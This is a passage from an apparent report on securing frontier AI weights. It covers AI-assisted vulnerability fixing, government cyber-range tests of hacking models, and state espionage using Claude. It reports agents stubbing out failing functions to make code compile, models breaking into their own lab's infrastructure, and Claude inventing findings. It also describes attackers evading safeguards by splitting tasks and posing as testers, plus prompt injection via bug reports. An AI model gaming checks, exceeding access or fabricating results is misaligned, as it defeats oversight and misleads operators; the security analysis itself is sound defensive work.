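Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the backlog nearly tripled. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. There is also a backlog before reporting. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found.

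The true record may be somewhat better, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without independent review, so some may be false alarms. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases a patch, even if few users have installed it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that the company was asking people to trust results it would not release in detail. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, but outsiders can use it to check the details only after they are released.

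A lab is in a better position than a volunteer, because it controls its own code and can pay people to fix it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes even faster work on the Chrome browser, where two consecutive versions fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. AI agents propose several fixes for a bug, another agent criticises them, others write tests, and a developer reviews the result. Google now takes one or two days to assess a bug, fix it, test the fix and release it, but then it often has to wait for users to restart their browsers. A lab can restart its own servers, though this may interrupt a training run.

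OpenAI has tried something similar on its own systems. *The defender's window is closing* describes an emergency effort in which more than 250 people used the company's models to search over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents wrote all the patches, and OpenAI later had to withdraw only 0.53 percent of them. The agents' raw findings were much less reliable. OpenAI identified 37 percent as duplicates, and the agents could reproduce only 19.5 percent in running software. Among findings that had been through this test, the false-positive rate was 0.81 percent.

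These figures measure the accuracy of the process, but not how many flaws remain or whether a state could still get in. In November OpenAI announced plans for another round, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will help test its defences.

### Rewriting software and proving it correct

A lab could rewrite its software in a language that prevents whole classes of flaws, instead of finding flaws one at a time. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released or writes past the end of the space it reserved. The compiler for the language Rust, which turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that could use released memory, and Rust programs normally stop before writing past the end of reserved space.

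The best-documented trial is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes converting 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated a file, and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

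The project suited AI unusually well, because Bun already had a test suite that worked whatever language the program was written in. The new version passed all of the suite's more than one million checks before Sumner accepted it. He still found 19 new faults afterwards, mostly where code that looked the same in both languages behaved differently. At one stage, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders. In security software, a placeholder could remove a check on who may read the weights. Ordinary tests might miss this, because they usually confirm that permitted actions work, not that forbidden ones fail.

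Rust also does not remove every memory error. About 4 percent of the new code is in blocks where the compiler's protections are partly switched off, often because that code calls older libraries.

The new version took longer to release than to write. Anthropic first shipped it inside its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, 45 days after the rewrite began. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained it, but Bun's own release of it was still only a preview.

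At Bun's rate of about 31 cents a line, a lab with a billion lines of code would pay about $310 million to rewrite everything. That is well below the $1.3 billion at which Parekh values opening new computing capacity a month early, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An SL5 enclave should also contain only the software it needs, which would leave less code to rewrite. Writing good enough tests and approving the results would be harder than paying for the rewrite.

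Mathematical proof could give more assurance than tests. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, hopes that models' skill in mathematics will make it practical to prove software secure, which has been too laborious for people to do widely. This could shorten one of SL5's most specialised tasks. However, a proof covers only the properties that engineers write down, so a program can match its specification and still run on a machine that leaks secrets through its radio emissions.

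AI can also handle more routine work. Brockman asked a public OpenAI model to examine his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including an outdated software library and unencrypted internal traffic, and it then fixed them in about an hour. A simple website is a very easy case, but similar oversights can let an intruder into a large network. Brockman also says that AI now makes the first assessment of almost all of OpenAI's security alerts.

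### Automated test attacks

Anthropic's trial of automated red-teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, had a more one-sided result. The trial targeted its classifiers, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which reward outsiders for getting past the filters. It gave an automated system the same eight questions and tested it against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

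The classifier trial is good evidence that AI can test a filter, but weak evidence about network security. Someone attacking a classifier sends text and soon learns whether it worked, so an automated system can try many variations. A thief who wants model weights has to get into the network, gain wider access, find the files and send out terabytes of data, and any mistake may alert the defenders. The trial also did not involve guards, suppliers or employees who might take a bribe.

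IFP proposes a more realistic test, in which US intelligence and military agencies would attack important AI systems every three months using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. AI could help plan such an exercise and carry out the software attacks, but it could not replace the people who attempt the break-ins.

### The effect on the schedule

Suppose that an SL5 project takes 30 months, with each task starting when the previous one ends. AI makes 40 percent of the work five times faster and does not affect the rest. The project then takes

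30 × (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 20.4 months.

If AI makes 40 percent of a 30-month schedule go five times faster, the lab finishes 9.6 months early. Even if AI did that 40 percent instantly, the other 18 months would remain. More generally, if AI speeds up a share p of a schedule of length T by a factor s, the new length is T(1 − p + p/s).

A lab would work on software and facilities at the same time. If the software takes 12 months and the facilities take 30, the project takes 30 months. Doing the software work five times faster would cut it to 2.4 months, but the project would still take 30.

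The table adds two more invented cases.

| Case | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in sequence, 40% of the work five times faster | 30 months | 20.4 months |
| The same, but a quarter of the software work is human review that stays slow | 30 months | 22.8 months |
| Software and facilities in parallel | 30 months | 30 months |
| The same, followed by six months of joint testing that AI halves | 36 months | 33 months |

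The engineering plans for SL5 look more like the parallel cases, since a lab can prepare software and vet staff while builders work on the site. AI would then make the lab secure sooner mainly by speeding up work that must wait for the building and chips, such as installation and final testing. It would help more at a lab that already had a suitable site and hardware, because software might then be the slowest part.

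Faster software work can also lower the chance of theft before the build-out is finished. Suppose software flaws account for half of the 0.3 thefts a year in the earlier example, and employees, suppliers and physical access account for the rest. If AI immediately halved the software share, it would reduce the risk of theft as much as finishing the build-out half a year earlier. But attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws, so a lab would have to improve faster than they do to gain this much.

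### The defenders' window

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, argues that AI can give defenders an advantage now, but that they must act soon because this "defender's window" may not last. Defenders can let AI agents read their source code, which outside attackers often don't have. Labs can also give trusted defenders their strongest hacking models before similar ones become widely available. According to Brockman, the best open-weight models are only a few months behind in hacking skills.

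The security researcher Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders have further advantages, since they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. He also argues that skilled teams can already break into any organisation they choose, so AI may add less to their abilities than to those of defenders. This is a reasonable point about a lab with ordinary protection, but it is weaker for a lab approaching SL5, where a better model could allow a top-priority state operation to succeed when it might otherwise fail.

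Saxe thinks the outcome depends on how quickly each side adopts the tools. IFP expects defenders to be slower because they have to test and approve their changes. OpenAI's emergency effort supports IFP's view, even though its staff gave the work priority over almost everything else. They had to pause sending findings to teams until the agents got better at removing duplicates, and people still reviewed important changes. Follow-up checks showed that some fixes had entered the main code without reaching all the machines that needed them.

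Some of these delays are cheap to remove. Google says people used to spend 5 to more than 30 minutes assessing each security report. At 30 minutes each, Anthropic's 37,966 possible flaws would take about 19,000 hours to assess, or two weeks for a team of 250. Reproducing a complicated flaw can take much longer, but a rich lab could still afford to review its own findings.

Approval is harder to speed up, because a faulty patch can stop a training run or create a new security flaw. SL5 also requires staff to get every fix signed and then carry it across the air gap or send it through a tightly controlled link. A lab at SL5 might therefore patch more slowly than Google patches Chrome, although outsiders could reach far fewer of its flaws.

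A window of a few months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but far too short to build a shielded data centre. Labs may get a new head start with each stronger model, since they can use it before anyone else, but they would have to search their systems for flaws again each time. OpenAI sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt, which is a reason to be cautious about the benefits it claims for them. Its advice to start at once is sound even if the window is longer than it expects.

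### Whether AI can replace the slow measures

AI would bring the security date forward much more if it let a lab skip some of the slow work. For example, if agents inside an enclave did most of the maintenance and research, fewer people would need access, so the lab would have fewer to vet. It would still need trusted people to approve operations on the weights, and would still have to vet its builders and suppliers.

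Chips are another source of delay. If AI made it quick to prove that a lab's operations never leak the weights, the lab might not have to wait for the next generation of accelerators. But proofs about software would not stop a technician from tampering with a chip or reading its signals.

AI might also make isolation more tolerable for researchers by rebuilding their tools to work without an internet connection. For a prototype like Anthropic's, an agent could adapt and test workloads much faster than a person could. AI offers no comparable shortcut for securing buildings, because better monitoring software does not block radio signals or remove a listening device from a wall.

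Substituting AI for other protections also makes a lab more dependent on one kind of system. RAND's higher security levels rely on several independent layers of defence. If the same model writes a patch, reviews it and monitors the logs, an attack it fails to recognise could get past all three safeguards. Sumner's separate reviewers caught serious mistakes, but they were copies of the model that made those mistakes. Google's scanning system uses different models, including open-weight ones, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

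### AI agents as a new way in

An agent that secures a network needs access to it, and an attacker may be able to turn that access against the lab. The Frontier Model Forum warns about agents that can see private data, read material from untrusted sources and communicate externally. A security agent could easily do all three, for instance by reading the lab's code, processing bug reports from strangers and sending replies. An attacker could hide instructions in a bug report that trick the agent into sending back passwords. The Forum suggests that no agent in a high-risk role should have all three abilities, but that restriction makes agents less useful.

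An agent can also do damage without an attacker's help. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Google's scanning agents read source code on locked-down machines without general internet access. A separate system blocks any network request not on an approved list, and the agents cannot open files outside the folders Google has chosen. These limits make the agents much safer, but people or other systems then have to install and test the fixes, so the lab saves less time.

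The results of the search also need protection. An AI agent that examines a whole lab produces a list of the lab's unfixed flaws, often with working demonstrations and a map of how the systems connect. A spy who stole that list would have a guide to reaching the weights, so the lab has to guard the list closely until it has fixed the flaws.

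## Controlled tests of AI hacking ability

The skills that help a lab find flaws in its own systems also help attackers. The most detailed public measurements of these skills come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models before and after release. AISI uses short tasks to measure how quickly models improve, and simulated networks to see whether they can carry out a whole attack. In late 2026, AISI used its hardest network for the first time, and two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. However, nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, and the models started with more access than AISI had intended.

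### Time horizons

Each task in AISI's "narrow" suite tests a limited skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI gives every task a length, which is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, it then estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. This is the model's time horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

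Each attempt can use at most 2.5 million tokens, so that AISI can compare old and new models on equal terms. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the best horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, after t months it is

H₀ × 2^(t/d).

AISI has shortened its estimate of the doubling time, d. In November 2025 it put d at about eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an upper bound, so progress may already have been faster. By February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering first appeared. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the horizon's yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

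The February estimate does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering, which use different tasks. This agreement supports the estimate, though the two sets of tests cover many of the same models and related skills.

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than the trend. The suite has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take 23 months, but Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day. AISI could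 not tell whether the two models were a one-off leap or the start of a faster trend.

The suite can't settle this, because AISI can't find a model's horizon without tasks that the model fails. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the token limit, and always solved the sixth when the limit was removed. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of several days. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve 80 percent of all tasks of this length would have a 26 percent chance of solving all six in a random sample.

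Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. On AISI's expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some of the tasks the models still fail must therefore be fairly short.

A model's time horizon also isn't a direct measure of its ability to steal weights. In RAND's framework, a standard operation by a leading state (OC4) takes 100 people a year, or roughly 200,000 hours of work. But most of that work consists of much shorter tasks, so a model with a horizon of a few days could do a large part of it.

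### The first two cyber ranges

Narrow tasks do not show whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, so AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The first to attract wide attention, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. To do this, a model has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer programs.

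Models improved quickly on this range but at first could not finish it. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. A few weeks after the report, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

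AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The table shows how many of each model's attempts completed the whole attack.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average 16 of 32 steps) | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
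| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Two identical models with a 45 percent success rate would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had completed it before. If the newer version was stronger, a lab can make a model noticeably better at hacking without announcing a new one, and a state's tools could similarly improve between public releases.

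Both ranges were easy targets because AISI had deliberately left a route through each, given the agent network access from the start, and included no defenders or defensive tools. The agent also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and began building harder ranges.

### Zero Energy

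AISI published the results from its hardest range on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI lab's network more closely than AISI's other published ranges do. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted attack route.

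*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range's defences. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, administration and research. Staff log in through a single system, and administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines tries to detect and block attacks automatically.

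Each model started on a separate machine connected to the network, but had no network account. Its goal was to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research group's main administrator account. Anyone with this hash can take control of the group's Windows systems. AISI told the models the goal but not how to reach it.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
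|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out only in July, did not succeed, although AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost was $168, about a sixth of the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker, though an amateur would not normally have a model with its safeguards switched off.

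The models' methods of breaking in may matter more than their speed. They analysed network protocols and Windows internals and cryptography, then designed experiments to test their hypotheses about possible weaknesses. When they lacked a tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Until recently, developing a new technique for a particular network required scarce and expensive experts.

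Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this range. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they provide little evidence about how many other well-defended networks the model could breach. The models could succeed every time on Zero Energy and fail elsewhere if it has one weakness that they are good at exploiting.

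The results also lack a human baseline. Some news reports contrasted the five months that experts spent on the range with the model's five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the experts spent those months building the network, not breaking into it. A skilled human team might have needed far less than five months to break in.

AISI misconfigured the range's router, which let models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI considers their position similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

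Some of the defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because it did not work well in the simulation. Intruders often use such secrets to move through a network. The systems also lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards, although *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. The automatic protection was running, but no people or AI agents were on hand to investigate an alarm and throw the intruder out.

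The range is small, which makes it harder to compare with a real company. Zero Energy has no cloud services, ordinary users or forgotten old systems, so an intruder has fewer weak points to exploit but also less to search through. Its published defences look closest to RAND's SL2, but they fall short of it because they do not include staff who respond to attacks, as industry best practice normally does. The results do not show that a model could get past the measures of SL3 and above.

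AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, but an attacker misusing the public service would have to get past them. In OpenAI's test of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A state that had stolen the weights or trained a similar model itself would not face these safeguards, so disabling them makes the test more realistic for that attacker.

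Even with its flaws, Zero Energy is much stronger evidence than the earlier ranges. AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest risk rating for hacking. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Chen's *OpenAI五小时攻破最难"黑客考题"* (2026) reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the newest models could possibly, and even probably, breach some British companies with typical security. He was describing ordinary companies, most of which have invested far less in security than a frontier lab should.

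### Tests by other organisations

AISI has not yet tried Zero Energy on other developers' models, so the best check on its results comes from different tests. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

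| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. But neither model solved any elite challenges. GPT-6 Astra found several real zero-days. One let it run its own commands on servers using a popular open-source database. Another gave it control of part of a common web browser, though Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally contains such an attack.

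Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The same model succeeded on every attempt at Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened. The two groups evidently use the word differently. Zero Energy was also missing updates, had no defenders and accidentally gave the attacker a head start, which probably explains part of the contrast. Irregular's elite category may be the more relevant test for weight theft, since an SL5 lab is meant to be among the hardest targets in the world. Irregular's results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much quicker on Zero Energy.

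GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at avoiding detection. It scored 52 percent on Irregular's evasion tasks, up from 51 percent, while the average score on longer attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent. If, for example, an attack took five steps and each had an independent 52 percent chance of going unnoticed, only about 4 percent of attacks would escape notice throughout. A lab that watches its network closely could therefore stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed.

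*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Depending on the network, the attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases without defenders and 0 to 55 percent with them. In a military scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a business scenario, the same model only limited the damage, tripling the time the attacker needed and reducing the number of machines it took over by 45 percent.

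A smaller model that can run on an organisation's own hardware did about as well in the military scenario, and noticed the business attack in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. This is encouraging for labs, which would not want to send records from a sensitive network to an outside service. The experiments also showed that controlling login details is valuable, because every successful move from one machine to another relied on them. But the experiments date from April, before models improved greatly in the following months. A 55 percent success rate would also be far too high for a lab that must prevent every theft.

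Other tests suggest that AI attackers can already get past some defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides a set of cyber ranges open to other researchers. In its tests, frontier systems exploited real flaws in web software, moved through company-like networks and altered their malicious code to avoid the protections on individual machines. They also found flaws the designers had not included. The systems completed only part of the tasks, so the results show that these abilities exist but do not establish that they are reliable.

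The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that, in tests by the security firm XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code. Its performance fell more when it lost access to a running copy of the software than when it lost the source code. This supports keeping weights in isolated enclaves, where an attacker who has stolen the code still can't experiment on the live system. A well-funded state could try to build a replica, but it would have to match the lab's settings and hardware closely.

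### What the tests leave out

A range usually covers only the middle of a theft. The first two ranges gave the agent network access at the start, and Zero Energy accidentally did much the same. A real attacker must first gain that access, for example by exploiting an internet-facing server or tricking an employee. This limitation matters less for a state that already has a spy inside the lab or access through a supplier.

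Zero Energy also leaves out the end of the theft. An agent completes it once it has the administrator's hash, without having to reach any weights or copy them out. If a lab tightly limits outgoing traffic, the copying alone could take months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted less than a day, so we can't tell from it whether an agent could stay hidden that long while staff install updates, change passwords and investigate odd traffic.

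*StealthBench* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks measure what an agent achieves but not how quietly it does so. In its tests, another AI model reads the full record of an attack and judges the attacker's stealth. This is a useful start, but a model's judgment of what defenders would notice is weaker evidence than the reaction of real defenders. Scores from tests without alarms may also be misleading, because an agent that can try everything without being caught has no reason to be careful. The same agent might be much slower on a guarded network, or might hide well if told to.

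No cyber range tests the physical and human attack routes on RAND's list. A very capable hacking model could make little difference to many of these routes, and they may be the easiest way into a lab with an air gap.

### Why the tests can understate ability

The tests can also understate what models could do in a state's hands. AISI's narrow tasks allow only 2.5 million tokens, and without that cap, success rates become too high to calculate a time horizon. The ranges allow up to 100 million tokens, but on The Last Ones the models were still improving at that limit. A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* RAND assumes a budget of $10 million for a standard state operation, enough for more than 100,000 such runs.

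A larger budget also allows repeated attempts. A model that completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 10 more attempts, if the attempts are independent. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Repetition helps most when the attacker can practise out of sight, for example by searching for flaws in a copy of the software the lab uses.

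AISI generally runs its models in simple scaffolds, which are the programs that let a model use tools and divide up its work. AISI found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate on a standard software engineering test by almost 40 percent. That advantage has since shrunk, but a state could build a scaffold specifically for attacking AI labs. The models also had no internet access in Zero Energy, so they could not look up documentation or download tools.

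Perhaps the largest omission is human help. AISI tested the models alone, whereas a state would combine them with experienced hackers, stolen passwords and its own stock of zero-days. Some agents get stuck on one step of an attack and never reach later steps that they might be able to complete. An expert who supplied the missing step could let the agent continue. According to Thesis9, AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" and has not measured how much the models would add to the work of a skilled human team.

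## Observed attacks by states and intrusions at AI labs

Real attacks can show how AI models perform alongside experienced hackers, which AISI's tests do not measure. Since 2025, Anthropic has caught several espionage groups using its models, and governments have begun to report attacks that they believe involved AI. AI labs have also had intrusions. In the public cases, AI mostly helped attackers use familiar methods faster and against more victims. None of these cases involved the theft of a leading lab's weights.

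### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, including at major technology companies and government agencies.

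The hackers chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The hackers stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the use of a flaw or decide which data to keep.

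Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If each attack took the same total effort as before, the hackers could run five to ten times as many with the same staff. The real gain was probably smaller, because they had to check Claude's results, which it often exaggerated and sometimes invented. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

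Anthropic does not describe the victims' defences. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, which suggests that a skilled person could have found the same weaknesses without AI, though more slowly. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI reduces the labour a state needs for hacking, but weak evidence that it lets a state breach networks it could not breach before. A spy agency that wants useful data from anywhere can also accept failure at most of its targets, while one that wants a frontier model has only a few labs to target.

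### Espionage groups in 2026

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic judges cyber uplift, or how much AI helps attackers, by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and gives no overall figure. It cannot compare a group with the same group working without AI, so its evidence of uplift consists of examples.

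The clearest state-linked case involves a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's findings match public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also used stolen credentials to break into a government technology authority in North Africa, where it took more than 300,000 national identity records.

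The victims' security probably varied widely. Ukrainian ministries have long experience of Russian hacking, but the group also broke into at least three hotel wi-fi suppliers to reach the guests. It mainly got in by tricking people into approving a login through a genuine sign-in process, which can work even when the software has no flaw.

AI helped GTG-20006 at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It may have helped most by keeping the group's malware hidden. Security products often detect malware by its known features, and groups used to lose time after each detection because people had to build a new version. GTG-20006's AI agents watched for detections, then changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

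This method makes GPT-6 Astra's score of 52 percent on Irregular's evasion tasks less reassuring, because a group that can rehearse against a copy of the security product needs only one version that works. If each version had an independent 52 percent chance of going unnoticed, at least one of four would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Rehearsal helps less against staff who watch for unusual behaviour, because an attacker cannot easily simulate them.

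Another group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage but does not call it state-sponsored. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and it reached a retailer's internal systems. Anthropic does not say how well these organisations protected themselves.

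GTG-10007 matters for weight security mainly because it searched for zero-days. Its agents reverse-engineered the firmware of network equipment, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code on copies in a lab. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders.

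In its 2024 scores, RAND treated ready access to many zero-days as mainly a state capability. A small group that includes students may now be approaching that capability, at least for some kinds of equipment. But the dozen findings were only possible flaws, and a flaw in a network device would not by itself get an attacker through the several independent barriers of SL3 and above.

Anthropic says that none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique and that people still chose the targets. In some of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Success also seems to depend heavily on the target. A lone French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, a higher success rate than the Chinese state group achieved in 2025. The hacktivist had newer models, but political parties and small media outlets are also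 probably easier to breach than large technology companies.

All these groups used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos and Fable models, and the one case of misuse it found with them was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by querying it. The real attacks on record therefore used weaker models than the ones that broke into Zero Energy, and they may understate what a state could do with the best current model.

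### The attacks on Canada, Britain and the European Union

On 30 November 2026 the Canadian government announced that it had detected intruders in its networks over several weeks, apparently using AI tools. The foreign ministry had discovered a breach of its online export permit system on 25 November, according to ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026). It shut the system down and restored it three days later. The government did not identify the attackers or say whether they had taken any information. So far the case is not evidence of a state attack, though a foreign state might well want to know who exports sensitive goods.

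The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Gaps exist in the federal government's approach* (2025) found that the government had tools to protect its systems but important gaps in monitoring and in responding to active attacks. The audit came out 13 months before the breach, so officials may have closed some of the gaps by then. The government says that AI helps attackers find and use well-known weaknesses more quickly, which leaves less time to respond. Nobody has shown that AI overcame strong defences.

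Two similar attacks came to light in the same month. One led Britain to take its online welfare and pension services offline, as *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports. The prime minister inferred from the speed and nature of the activity that the attackers had used AI, but did not say what the AI had done. Shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but stressed that they did not exploit new kinds of weakness.

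The evidence of AI use is more specific in the attack on the European Commission, which the Commission detected on 22 October. According to *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026), an EU official told Politico that investigators had identified a publicly available AI tool called ARTEX. The attack disrupted several internal applications for around ten days. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the attacker is unknown. Canada has not linked its case to either of the others.

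The Jerusalem Post also carried a report that hackers tied to China used an AI tool in breaches at the CIA and FBI. These agencies should be much harder to breach than a welfare department, but they also have ordinary office systems, so the importance of such a breach depends on which systems the hackers reached.

### Intrusions at the labs

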